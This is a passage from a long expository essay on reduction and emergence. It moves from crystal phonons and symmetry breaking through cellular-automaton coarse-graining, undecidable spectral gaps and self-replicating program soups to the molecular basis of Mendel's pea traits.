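When the wavelength is much longer than the spacing, sin(*ka*/2) is close to *ka*/2, so *ω* is close to *a*√(*K*/*m*) times *k*. Long waves therefore all travel at the same speed, *a*√(*K*/*m*), which is the speed of sound in the chain.

With the mass of an aluminum atom, 4.5 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, a spacing of 0.25 nanometers and a stiffness *K* of 25 newtons per meter, the speed of sound is about 5,900 meters per second. In the fastest vibration, neighboring atoms move in opposite directions about 7.5 trillion times a second. The stiffness is a round number of realistic size. To predict the speed of sound in a particular metal, a physicist would have to calculate *K* from the forces between its electrons and nuclei.

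Any motion of the chain is a sum of such waves. If *N* masses form a closed ring, there are *N* displacements and *N* wave variables,

*q*ₖ = (1/√*N*) Σ *u*ₙ e^(−*ikna*),

so nothing is lost in going from one set to the other. Each *q*ₖ obeys the equation of a single mass on a single spring. In quantum mechanics the energy of such an oscillator can change only in equal steps of *ħω*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A phonon is one of these steps, a single quantum of vibration in a single wave.

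For the fastest wave in the example, one phonon has an energy of 5.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 300 K the thermal energy *kT* (with *k* now Boltzmann's constant) is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so heat easily excites the wave. At 30 K the thermal energy is a tenth of that, and the wave almost always stays at its lowest energy. The formula that links temperature to the motion of atoms therefore fails in a very cold crystal.

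Franklin and Knox (2018), in *Emergence without limits*, describe the move to phonons as a change of variables and illustrate it with two masses on springs. The sum and the difference of the two displacements oscillate independently. If the middle spring glowed whenever it was compressed, the difference alone would explain the flashes, while an explanation in the original variables would need both displacements. Real crystals also require approximations. Physicists treat the nuclei separately from the much lighter electrons and assume that the nuclei move only slightly. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the crystal heats up, until at some temperature the separate vibrations can no longer be distinguished.

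Franklin and Knox call phonons emergent because the new variables allow explanations, for example of heat transport, that atomic displacements may not provide. They regard this emergence as compatible with reduction. In *Emergence-Free Duality*, Fortin and Pasqualini (2024) instead treat vibrating atoms and phonons as dual descriptions of the same solid, without emergence.

On either view, the displacements determine the phonon variables through a one-line definition, and Newton's law gives their frequencies. But the derivation assumed that the masses sit in a regular row, and Ellis thinks physics alone cannot supply this assumption.

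### The argument from symmetry

A symmetry is a change that leaves something as it was. The laws for electrons and nuclei depend only on the distances between particles, so shifting every particle by the same amount does not change the forces. This shift is therefore a symmetry of the laws. A crystal has less symmetry, because its pattern looks the same after a shift by one whole spacing but not after a shift by a third of a spacing. Physicists say the crystal breaks the symmetry spontaneously, since the laws do not favor any position.

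Let **m** be the lower-level laws, **S** a shift, **C** a coarse-graining procedure and **M** the higher-level theory that results. Ellis argues that

if **S**(**m**) = **m**, **C**(**m**) = **M** and **CS** = **SC**, then **S**(**M**) = **M**.

The condition **CS** = **SC** means that shifting and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then shifting. If we average symmetric laws by a procedure that favors no position, we get a symmetric theory, because **S**(**M**) = **S**(**C**(**m**)) = **C**(**S**(**m**)) = **C**(**m**) = **M**.

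The correct theory of a crystal lacks this symmetry. Ellis concludes that a physicist has to replace **m** with a modified theory **m′**, which adds a variable that breaks the symmetry, such as the electrical potential of the lattice. He holds that one can find this variable only by knowing the higher level, and that the crystal's properties, including its electrical conductivity, are therefore strongly emergent. He also regards phonons as a downward effect, because they would not exist without the lattice.

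### The symmetry of a law and the symmetry of a state

The algebra is correct, but **m** stands for the laws alone. A state can lack a symmetry that the laws have.

A ball rolls in a landscape with two valleys, where its potential energy is *V*(*x*) = (*x*² − 1)². Swapping left and right leaves *V* unchanged. With some friction, the ball comes to rest at *x* = 1 or *x* = −1, and neither position is symmetric. Suppose we coarse-grain by averaging the ball's position over the last minute. This procedure respects the symmetry, since reflecting the motion changes the sign of the average. Yet once the ball has rested in the right-hand valley for a minute, the average is 1, not 0. The symmetry of the law guarantees only that the mirror-image outcome is also possible.

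The ball also shows where the extra variable comes from. To study small vibrations in the right-hand valley, a physicist replaces *V* with the approximation 4(*x* − 1)². This law is no longer symmetric about zero, and it contains the position of the valley. That number comes from *V*, though it appears to come from outside, because the valleys are where the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 1), is zero and the curve bends upward. A ball of mass *m* vibrates with *ω* = √(8/*m*) in either valley, so calculating the frequency doesn't require knowing which valley the ball is in.

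The same procedure works for a crystal. The nuclei settle where their energy is lowest, which fixes the spacing *a*, and the curvature of the energy at that point gives the stiffness *K*. Ellis himself says that forming a crystal this way is only weakly emergent. In that case, a reasoner with unlimited time could deduce the conductivity from the laws for particles by first deducing the lattice and then using it to write down **m′**, from which the conductivity follows.

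Ellis says that a more detailed proof would have to separate the laws from the initial data, but that he did not attempt one because he thought it would obscure the key relations. Without that separation, however, the argument fails.

The conclusion is also too strong. Sliding a copper wire sideways by a third of an atomic spacing does not change how well it conducts. Conductivity and the speed of sound are symmetric under shifts, unlike the positions of the atoms, so the argument gives no reason why symmetric laws should fail to yield these properties.

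### Equilibrium and the infinite-size limit

Statistical physics provides a better version of Ellis's argument. Physicists describe a system in thermal equilibrium by averaging over all its microstates, giving equal weight to states of equal energy. If the laws are symmetric, every state has the same energy as its mirror image, and the two cancel in the average. Brauner (2024), in *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry*, proves that the equilibrium average of any quantity that breaks the symmetry must then be zero. A magnet would have no north pole, which he calls "a blatant contradiction with empirical evidence".

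His solution combines a weak outside influence with a large system. Suppose the *N* atoms of a magnet either all point up or all point down, and a weak magnetic field lowers the energy of each atom by *ε* if it points up and raises it by *ε* if it points down. In equilibrium, "up" is more probable than "down" by a factor of e^(2*Nε*/*kT*). Let *ε* be 10⁻¹⁵ *kT*, which at room temperature corresponds to a field roughly a hundred million times weaker than the Earth's. For a thousand atoms, the factor is practically 1, so the magnet has no preferred direction. For 10²² atoms, the factor is e to the power of 20 million.

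The result therefore depends on the order of two limits. If the field goes to zero first, the average magnetization is zero for a magnet of any size. If the size goes to infinity first, the magnetization remains when the field then goes to zero. Brauner treats this difference as the sign of spontaneous symmetry breaking.

No real magnet or crystal is infinite, and the theory uses the infinite limit to approximate a very large number of particles. Brauner notes that an asymmetric state may be only metastable, lasting a long time without being the true equilibrium, and that small disturbances can select one direction over another. In a large magnet, a spontaneous reversal would take far longer than anyone could wait. Both the weak field and the magnet's initial direction are facts about the particles and their surroundings, so taking the limit adds no information from a higher level.

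### Goldstone's theorem and the effective theory of sound

Ellis criticized, among other things, Luu and Meißner's 2019 statement that an emergent phenomenon has symmetries "identical to the symmetries of its constituents and their interactions". Taken literally, this statement rules out crystals, but in the same passage they added that an effective theory can realize the symmetries differently.

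Ellis also distinguishes symmetries that break at the level of particles, as with the Higgs field, from those that break only when a large structure forms, as in a crystal. He accepts that the first kind leads to weak emergence. In their 2020 reply, Luu and Meißner reject the distinction. They argue that symmetry breaking always starts locally, whether in a growing crystal or in the Higgs field, and always has consequences over large distances.

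They base their account of crystals on a theorem that Jeffrey Goldstone published in 1961. It applies to continuous symmetries, such as shifts by any distance, but not to a swap of left and right. When a continuous symmetry breaks spontaneously, waves exist whose frequency falls to zero as their wavelength grows. Relativistic theories have one kind of wave for each broken symmetry, but McKenzie notes that solids and liquids may have fewer.

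The chain of springs obeys the theorem. In its longest waves, whole stretches of the chain move together, the springs hardly stretch, and *ω* approaches zero. Suppose instead that an extra spring of stiffness *K*₀ tied each mass to a fixed peg. The law would then favor particular positions, and the frequencies would become

*ω*² = *K*₀/*m* + (4*K*/*m*) sin²(*ka*/2).

No wave could have an *ω* below √(*K*₀/*m*), so with pegs of any ordinary stiffness the chain would not carry audible sound. Real crystals do carry it, which shows that the symmetry of the laws still has effects inside the crystal, even though the arrangement of the atoms hides it.

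The chain also shows how physicists derive an effective field theory. Luu and Meißner list four ingredients: suitable variables, a gap between scales, the symmetries, and a rule for ranking terms by size. For waves much longer than *a*, a smooth function *u*(*x*, *t*) can replace the separate displacements. Expanding the equation of motion in powers of *a* gives

∂²*u*/∂*t*² = *v*²[∂²*u*/∂*x*² + (*a*²/12) ∂⁴*u*/∂*x*⁴ + ...], with *v* = *a*√(*K*/*m*).

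The symmetry excludes any term proportional to *u* itself, because adding the same constant to every displacement must not create a force. Each further term is smaller than the one before by a factor of roughly (*ka*)². For a wave 100 spacings long, the second term changes *ω*² by only 0.03 percent. For the shortest wave, two spacings long, the first term alone gives a frequency 57 percent too high, so the effective theory no longer works. One can find *v* by timing a sound, without knowing anything about atoms, or calculate it from *K*, *m* and *a*.

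According to Luu and Meißner, physicists can add electrons to such a theory of phonons. They can get the constants for the electron-phonon interaction from experiments or, in principle, calculate them from quantum electrodynamics "with appropriate boundary conditions", which are part of the physical state of the crystal and its surroundings.

### Leggett's complaint about Ohm's law

The physicist Anthony Leggett doubted that such derivations achieve much in practice. In *On the Nature of Research in Condensed-State Physics*, Leggett (1992) gave the example of Ohm's law, which states that the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage. He wrote that nobody had come close to deriving it from microscopic principles without many extra assumptions, which physicists would hardly have thought of if they had not already known the answer.

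The standard derivation of Ohm's law shows what he means. An electric field *E* accelerates an electron of charge *e* and mass *m* until it collides with something, on average after a time *τ*. The electron acquires an average drift velocity of *eEτ*/*m*. With *n* electrons per unit volume, the current density is (*ne*²*τ*/*m*)*E*, which is proportional to *E*, as Ohm's law requires. But this holds only if *τ* does not depend on *E*. LibreTexts' *The Ohm law and the Drude formula* starts from a nearly ideal gas of charged particles that scatter only rarely, and the result depends largely on assumptions like this. Leggett adds that physicists "prove" the law quite generally and then discover that superconductors do not obey it.

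Leggett attacked two claims. One is that research on solids consists of deducing their properties from the laws for atoms, and the example of Ohm's law is good evidence against it. The other is that these properties are simply consequences of the properties of the atoms. He rejected that too, but with a separate argument that he expected few if any of his colleagues to accept. The derivation he called "in principle and forever impossible" was that of statistical thermodynamics from mechanics, and he left out his reasons as too technical. His complaint about Ohm's law shows how much physicists rely on knowing the answer, but not that the extra assumptions are false or that they could not be deduced from a complete description of the wire.

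### The superconductivity challenge

Ellis's challenge about high-temperature superconductivity was part of a wider prediction that neither Luu and Meißner nor their colleagues in nuclear and particle physics would derive the tested properties of any superconductor "in a strictly bottom up way". He wrote that doing so would refute him.

Below its transition temperature, a superconductor has no electrical resistance and expels magnetic fields. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained this for ordinary metals in 1957 with BCS theory. A passing electron pulls the nearby nuclei slightly toward it, and the extra positive charge attracts a second electron. Phonons thus bind electrons into pairs, and the pairs flow without resistance.

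As McKenzie recounts, physicists mostly found the higher-level theories of superconductivity first. They described the currents and fields before they developed BCS theory. They later derived the Ginzburg–Landau theory, which describes the superconducting state without reference to individual electrons, from BCS theory, and the older London equations from Ginzburg–Landau. So physicists can often derive a higher-level theory after they have found it.

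Numerical predictions are harder. In BCS theory, the transition temperature is roughly proportional to e^(−1/*λ*), where *λ* measures how strongly electrons and phonons interact. If *λ* rises by 10 percent, from 0.30 to 0.33, the transition temperature rises by 35 percent, so small errors in *λ* become large errors in the predicted temperature. McKenzie reports that computed transition temperatures often differ from the measured ones by around 50 percent and vary with the approximations used for the electrons. He adds that successful predictions of new superconducting materials are rare.

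Two of the successes are hydrogen-rich compounds, H₃S and LaH₁₀. Theorists calculated that both would superconduct under extreme pressure, and experimenters later made them and found that they do. Such calculations start from a chemical composition and a pressure. A computer searches for the most stable arrangement of nuclei at that pressure, and an approximate quantum theory of the electrons then gives the phonon frequencies and *λ*. Theorists usually set the repulsion between the electrons to a customary value instead of computing it.

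These predictions do not meet Ellis's standard of a strictly bottom-up derivation, because the theorists already knew what superconductivity was and used equations that others had developed to explain it. But they pose a problem for his symmetry argument. He says that the symmetry-breaking information, which here is the crystal structure, must come from the higher level, but the computer finds that structure by comparing energies, without an experimenter supplying it.

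Nobody predicted the copper-oxide superconductors, which Ellis had most in mind, and they remain much less well understood. In 2020 Luu and Meißner acknowledged that no successful effective field theory covered high-temperature superconductors. The electrons in these materials interact so strongly that the usual separation of scales becomes unclear, and a working theory may need further variables, such as fluctuations in the electrons' spins. McKenzie wrote in July 2026 that BCS theory fails for such materials, but that a version of it describes their superconducting state surprisingly well.

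Luu and Meißner compare the problem to one in their own field, calculating the Hoyle state. This is an excited state of the carbon nucleus that stars need to make carbon in quantity. Theorists long considered the problem intractable, but in 2011 they first calculated the state from the forces between protons and neutrons, using better methods and faster computers.

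## Artificial worlds whose laws are fully known

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells change together by one fixed rule that depends only on the states of nearby cells. Whoever programs it knows its laws completely, whereas physicists who study a real crystal can always wonder whether their starting equations leave something out. The pattern of cells is the whole microstate, so the pattern and the rule together determine everything that happens at higher levels. The open questions are which higher-level variables have short definitions and laws of their own, and whether anyone can find them without knowing in advance what to look for.

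### A dictionary entry for a glider

In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbors. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbors are alive. In every other case the cell is dead at the next step.

A glider consists of five live cells. The table follows one of them, giving each cell's column and row, with rows counted downward.

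| Step | Live cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0) (2,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) |
| 1 | (0,1) (2,1) (1,2) (2,2) (1,3) |
| 2 | (2,1) (0,2) (2,2) (1,3) (2,3) |
| 3 | (1,1) (2,2) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) |
| 4 | (2,1) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) |

The last pattern is the original moved one cell right and one cell down. Gliders pass through four stages and can travel in four diagonal directions, which gives 16 of the 512 possible arrangements of a three-by-three block. The dictionary entry defines a glider as a three-by-three block that has one of these 16 arrangements and is surrounded by dead cells.

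In the Game of Life, a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. This higher-level law is certain to hold for *n* steps if every other live cell is more than 2*n* cells away, because influences spread by at most one cell per step. The law may fail after a collision.

A computer could find this entry even if its programmer had never seen a glider. It would run each of the 511 nonempty arrangements for four steps and keep those that reappear in a different place. The programmer has to choose to look for patterns that last and move, but can define that criterion entirely in terms of cells.

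A variable can also be easy to define and still have no law. The fraction of live cells, *p*, has a simpler definition than a glider. If live cells were scattered independently, the fraction at the next step would be

*p*(next) = 28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵(3 − *p*),

and the population could hold steady at about 37 percent. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, ran 3,030 simulations of 5,000 steps each on a grid of 201 by 201 cells. From starting densities between about 7 and 70 percent, most populations settled near 2.9 percent. The formula fails because the rules soon arrange the live cells into clusters, and the arrangement matters. Four live cells in a square survive forever, while four scattered ones die at once. Two states with the same density can thus have different futures, so density doesn't satisfy the consistency condition.

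The long-run density is only weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, however surprising it may be, because simulating the grid is a way of deducing the density from the rules. Schmickl classifies it as strongly emergent because he found no model based on the rules that predicts it without a simulation.

### Searching for coarse-grained rules

The simplest automata are single rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these "elementary" rules. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld used a computer to search them for higher-level variables.

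Their method divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and searches for a map *P* that turns each block into one cell of a new automaton. The map must satisfy the consistency condition exactly, with one step of the new rule corresponding to *N* steps of the old one. They exclude maps that send every block to the same value.

Rule 105 gives an example that can be checked by hand. It adds a cell, its two neighbors and 1, and the cell becomes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. When the rule is applied twice, most of the terms cancel, and each cell becomes the sum of itself and the cells two places to its left and right, again keeping only odd or even. The row can be divided into blocks of two cells, with *P* equal to 1 if the cells in a block are equal and 0 if they differ. Two steps of rule 105 then change the values of *P* in the same way as one step of another elementary rule, rule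 150, which adds a cell and its two neighbors and keeps only odd or even. For example, *P* maps the blocks 11, 01 and 00 to 1, 0 and 1. Two steps of rule 105 turn the middle block into 10, which *P* maps to 0. Rule 150 also gives 0, because the sum of 1, 0 and 1 is even. The same cancellation works for every row, so whether the two cells in a block are equal is a variable that follows its own exact law.

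Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, in some cases by allowing the new automaton more than two states. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and color reversals. They suspected that they had failed on these because they lacked computing power, since the number of maps from blocks of N cells to 0 or 1 is 2 raised to the power 2ᴺ. There are 65,536 maps for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven.

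Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. Their program assigns values to blocks one at a time and abandons an assignment as soon as it breaks the equation. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells. The 16 exceptions remained, and nobody had a way to prove that no larger block would work for them.

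These successes matter because the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their state after a million steps much faster than running all million steps. He thought that such systems are common in nature and that this explains why physicists struggle with complex systems. But an automaton that is irreducible at the level of cells can still have higher-level variables that are easy to predict. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Grouping its cells into blocks of three, and counting a block as black only when all three cells are black, discards detail narrower than three cells. The blocks then obey rule 128, under which black regions shrink at a constant rate, which makes the blocks easy to predict.

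The strongest cases are automata that can carry out any computation, such as rule 110, because no algorithm can answer every question about their long-run behavior. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained rule 110 to rule 0, in which every cell becomes 0 after one step, but they admit that this is trivial. Some five-cell patterns can appear only in the starting row, so a variable that registers one of them is 0 at every later step. They got a better result with a 14-state automaton, built by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can imitate any other automaton. Its design leaves part of the rule table open. When those entries are filled in so that a cell keeps its value, blocks of two cells map onto a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. The map picks out three kinds of lasting structure and discards the complicated activity around them.

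The 240 include trivial cases like that of rule 110, and many of Song and Grochow's additions are also trivial, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Still, the search is evidence against Ellis's claim that grouping microstates requires higher-level concepts. The computer used no such concepts. It tried maps and kept those that satisfied an equation, and some of these were informative. However, the equation does not pick out the variables people care about. As Israeli and Goldenfeld put it, the system fixes the set of valid maps, and the observer is free to choose among them.

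### What no algorithm can compute

Some theorists have used the same kind of automaton to argue that higher-level properties cannot be derived at all. They rely on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, applied this to the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet. Each site of a square lattice holds a spin, 0 or 1, that interacts with its four neighbors. They designed blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement performs a logical operation, with the input along one edge and the output along the opposite edge. When the blocks are tiled together, each layer of the lattice represents the next step of an automaton, and a magnetic field along the edge of the lattice sets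 the starting row. They then added large "magnifier" blocks that are all 0s or all 1s depending on a single cell of the automaton. The magnetization, the fraction of spins in state 1, then depends almost entirely on how many cells are alive on average over all time. For an automaton that can run any program, no algorithm can compute that average in every case, so no algorithm can compute the lowest-energy magnetization of every such infinite lattice from its interactions.

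Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for quantum spins. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a system from its lowest state to the next one. They studied this gap in square lattices of *L* by *L* spins as *L* grows without limit. For each whole number *n*, they constructed an interaction between neighboring spins that depends on whether a certain universal computer halts on input *n*. If it halts, the gap stays at 1 or more. Otherwise, the energies above the lowest state form a continuous band. A general method for telling the two cases apart would solve the halting problem.

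Gu and colleagues conclude that a "theory of everything" might not explain all macroscopic order. Their results are correct, but they concern infinite systems. A magnet with *N* spins has 2ᴺ arrangements, and a computer with enough time could calculate the energy of each one and read off the magnetization of the lowest. The gap of a finite quantum lattice can likewise be calculated from a finite table of numbers. An organism also has finitely many particles, so these results don't rule out a dictionary for it. Gu and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that physicists need infinite systems to understand phase transitions. That is a good reason to study infinite models, but it doesn't show that a finite magnet has properties its spins don't determine.

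The results also concern whole families of systems. Turing's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every input, but someone might still settle any particular case with a special argument. However, Cubitt and colleagues also prove that, for some particular infinite lattices, the existence of a gap can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, though they cannot say which lattices these are.

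Their work still shows that extrapolating from small samples can mislead. Some of their lattices look gapless as they grow, until a gap suddenly opens at a certain size, and no algorithm can compute that size in general. They described their models as highly artificial and did not know whether small changes would spoil the effect. Small changes can spoil it in a later version for one-dimensional chains. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, added an arbitrarily weak term to the energy of each site. With that term, a computer can decide whether there is a gap by checking chains up to a fixed length.

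In a related claim, the biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that evolution keeps creating new functions and niches, so nobody can list in advance the variables that a future biology will need. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, tested this claim on abstract systems with fixed microstates. If a deterministic system has finitely many states, there are finitely many ways to group them and the system must eventually repeat itself, so an exhaustive search can determine which variables will ever matter. He also constructs a system with infinitely many states whose candidate variables are all known, but for which deciding whether a given variable will ever be needed for prediction is equivalent to the halting problem.

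### Scoring the possible levels

An exhaustive search soon becomes impractical, since even a system with only eight states has 4,140 possible groupings. Researchers have therefore looked for a score to identify the good ones.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed effective information. Set the system to each of its *n* states with equal probability, call that state *C*, and let *E* be the state one step later. Then

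effective information = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E*|*C*).

*H* measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). *H*(*E*) is the uncertainty about the later state, and *H*(*E*|*C*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *C* is known. The score is high when each state has a definite effect and different states have different effects.

Suppose a system has four states. From *a*, *b* or *c* it moves at random to *a*, *b* or *c*, each with probability 1/3, and from *d* it stays at *d*. The four later states are equally likely overall, so *H*(*E*) is 2 bits. Knowing the earlier state leaves an uncertainty of log₂3 = 1.58 bits in three cases out of four and none in the other, so *H*(*E*|*C*) is 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. Grouping *a*, *b* and *c* into one state gives a system with two states, neither of which ever changes, and its effective information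 is 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, revised the theory. They divide by log₂*n*, so that the score lies between 0 and 1, and write it as the sum of two parts minus 1:

determinism = 1 − *H*(*E*|*C*)/log₂*n*, and specificity = *H*(*E*)/log₂*n*.

The four-state system scores 0.41 and its grouped version scores 1. The earlier theory already contained this score under another name. The new step is to compare each grouping with all the finer groupings beneath it and credit it only with its gain over the best of them. The groupings with a positive gain form the "emergent hierarchy". In one system with five states, only five of the 52 groupings had a positive gain. The largest gain belonged to the grouping that a person would choose, which separates the state where the system starts from the two it cycles through and the two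 where it ends up.

A critic can object that the increase comes from changing the starting probabilities. Giving the two grouped states equal probability means that *d* gets probability 1/2 and *a*, *b* and *c* get 1/6 each. If we set the original four states with those same probabilities, *H*(*E*) is 1.79 bits and *H*(*E*|*C*) is 0.79 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, so the higher level no longer has an advantage. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that with the same starting probabilities, grouping states can never increase the information that the present carries about the future.

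Jansma and Hoel defend equal probabilities at each level as a way of treating all possible interventions alike. They reject observed frequencies because a causal claim is about what would happen if someone intervened, but this doesn't explain why the interventions should be equally likely at the higher level instead of the lower one. They accept that the higher levels reduce to the lowest. Their score is best understood as a measure of how clean a causal description is, and it gives no reason to think that anything is missing from the microstate.

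Another approach is to require closure. A grouping has informational closure if someone who already knows the higher-level state could not predict later higher-level states any better by learning the microstate. This extends the consistency condition to systems that involve chance. In the four-state system, the grouping of *a*, *b* and *c* passes. Grouping *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* fails, because the system can return to the first group from *c* but not from *d*. Computational closure compares classes of past histories, where each class at a given level contains all the histories that lead to the same forecast. It requires that merging some of the lower-level classes yield the higher-level classes.

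Closure excludes bad variables but doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are interesting. For example, putting all four states into one group satisfies closure perfectly but is useless for prediction, like the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0.

### Replicators in a soup of programs

All of these methods look for any variable that follows a law, whereas biologists start with particular concepts, such as replication, and want to know where they apply. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) looked for replication in a world of computer programs that nobody had designed to replicate.

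The simulation starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move a pointer, add or subtract 1, copy a byte or repeat a loop. In each round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it, and cuts it in two again. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners. Random mutations also change a small fraction of the bytes. The computer does not score or reward any program.

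Self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, such programs had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so replicators present at the start could not explain most of the takeovers. With no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings, the share rose to about half. Replicators also arose in other programming languages, but not in SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write took 60 bytes. A variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator also produced none.

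Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Two of them have since helped to revise that conclusion in a study of *BFF* by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), which recorded when the first replicator appeared rather than when replicators took over. The soup needed an average of 5 million tested programs. Purely random strings needed 29 million, but random strings in which half the bytes were instructions needed only 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Random search therefore finds replicators faster than interaction does if someone who knows the language chooses the frequencies. Similarly, John Koza had earlier noticed that random search can find self-replicating programs in the language Lisp (*Self-replication and Computational Universality*, 2025). Replicators still need interaction to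 take over, because a program that never meets another cannot spread.

Researchers in both studies had to decide what counted as replication. The 2024 team used a measure of complexity that compares how varied the bytes are with how far standard compression software can shrink the soup. They designed it to be near zero for random noise and high for many copies of one varied string. It detects a replicator's takeover without examining individual programs, but misses a replicator that dies out early.

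Knierim and colleagues test directly whether a program replicates. They run it next to random bytes, take whatever it has written over them, run that next to new random bytes, and continue for five generations. They repeat the whole chain and count how many of the 64 bytes reliably survive in the same position. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator. They call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", although any value from about 20 up gives similar results. Requiring exact copying would be too strict, because many replicators leave some unused bytes uncopied. But the looser test can pass programs that don't keep replicating. One repetitive program passes with 56 bytes, but it shifts by two places with every copy until it destroys the part that does the copying.

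The test is therefore a physical definition of replication in the soup, and its length is manageable. But the researchers already knew what copying was, and they adjusted the test until it matched their judgment of individual programs, rather than deriving it from the rules of the language. They also built an instruction for copying a byte into the language, and *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* points out that the language's interpreter, the program that carries out the instructions, stays fixed.

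The same 2026 paper contrasts this with Nils Barricelli's earlier simulations, in which the norms governing the replicators defined the rules of interaction.

Using strings of 64 bytes also fixes in advance where one individual ends and the next begins. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues removed these boundaries in another experiment by putting all the code on a single tape of 65,536 bytes. Replicators still arose, but each was a stretch of tape with no marked ends, so an observer had to decide which bytes belonged to it.

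## Genes and dominance

Biologists used the concept of a gene for about half a century before anyone knew what genes are made of. They then identified the molecules, so genetics is the longest-studied attempt to translate a biological variable into physical terms.

### From Mendel's factor to DNA

In the 1850s and 1860s Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed varieties of garden pea that differed in a single trait. When he crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled ones, all the resulting seeds were round. He grew plants from these seeds and let them fertilize themselves. They produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

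Mendel explained such ratios by hereditary factors. In modern terms, a pea plant has two copies of each gene and passes one of them at random to each egg or pollen grain. The copies may be different versions, or alleles, here labeled *R* and *r*. When *Rr* plants fertilize themselves, a quarter of the offspring are *RR*, half are *Rr* and a quarter are *rr*. If *Rr* seeds are round like *RR* seeds, three quarters of the seeds are round, and geneticists call *R* dominant and *r* recessive.

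The calculation does not depend on what genes are made of. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Thomas Hunt Morgan said in his Nobel lecture that it made no difference to breeding experiments whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle. Morgan had shown with fruit flies that genes lie along chromosomes. Breeding experiments show only that a difference between alleles goes with a difference in a trait. Radick writes in *Making sense of Mendelian genes* that thoughtful biologists have insisted for over a century that a gene in this sense is a chromosomal difference and does not make a trait by itself.

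In 1988 Alison Smith found that wrinkled peas lack a starch-branching enzyme, according to the John Innes Centre's *A history of wrinkled-seeded research in pea*. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. Two years later, Madan Bhattacharyya and colleagues used an antibody against the enzyme to find its gene. Iowa State University's *Molecular basis of two traits studied by Mendel* (2023) describes how a piece of DNA interrupts this gene in wrinkled peas. The piece resembles a transposon, a sequence that can move around the genome. Without the enzyme, the seed makes less starch and retains more sugar. The sugar draws in extra water, and the seed wrinkles when it dries.

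The allele *r* can therefore be defined as the gene for the starch-branching enzyme with that insertion in it. But this does not define "wrinkled", because seeds can be wrinkled without *r*. *Genetic variation controlling wrinkled seed phenotypes in Pisum* reports that all but two of the wrinkled varieties in one large collection had either this allele or a mutation in a second gene.

### The seven traits

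Mendel studied seven traits in detail. In 2022 geneticists knew the genes behind only four of them (Sussmilch, Ross and Reid, 2022, *Mendel*). Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic and genetic insights into Mendel’s pea genes*, found genes or strong candidates for the other three. They sequenced 697 lines of pea and used a map of 154.8 million single-base differences to look for DNA differences that accompanied each trait. (Bases are the chemical units whose order makes up a DNA sequence.) They then narrowed the search by crossing plants and measuring gene activity.

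| Dominant / recessive form | Gene | Product | Change in the recessive allele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round / wrinkled seeds | *R* | Enzyme that branches starch | Insertion in the gene |
| Yellow / green seed interior | *I* | Enzyme that breaks down chlorophyll | Insertion, or a deletion in front of the gene |
| Purple / white flowers | *A* | Protein that switches on pigment genes | Several different mutations |
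| Tall / dwarf plants | *Le* | Enzyme that makes a growth hormone | One changed base |
| Green / yellow pods | *Gp* | Enzyme that makes chlorophyll | Deletion of about 100,000 bases beside the gene |
| Inflated / constricted pods | *P* or *V* | Signaling molecule (*P*); probably a protein that switches on genes (*V*) | Early stop signal (*P*); probably an insertion in front of the gene (*V*) |
| Flowers along the stem / bunched at the top | *Fa* | Receptor that helps to control the growing tip | Deletion of five bases |

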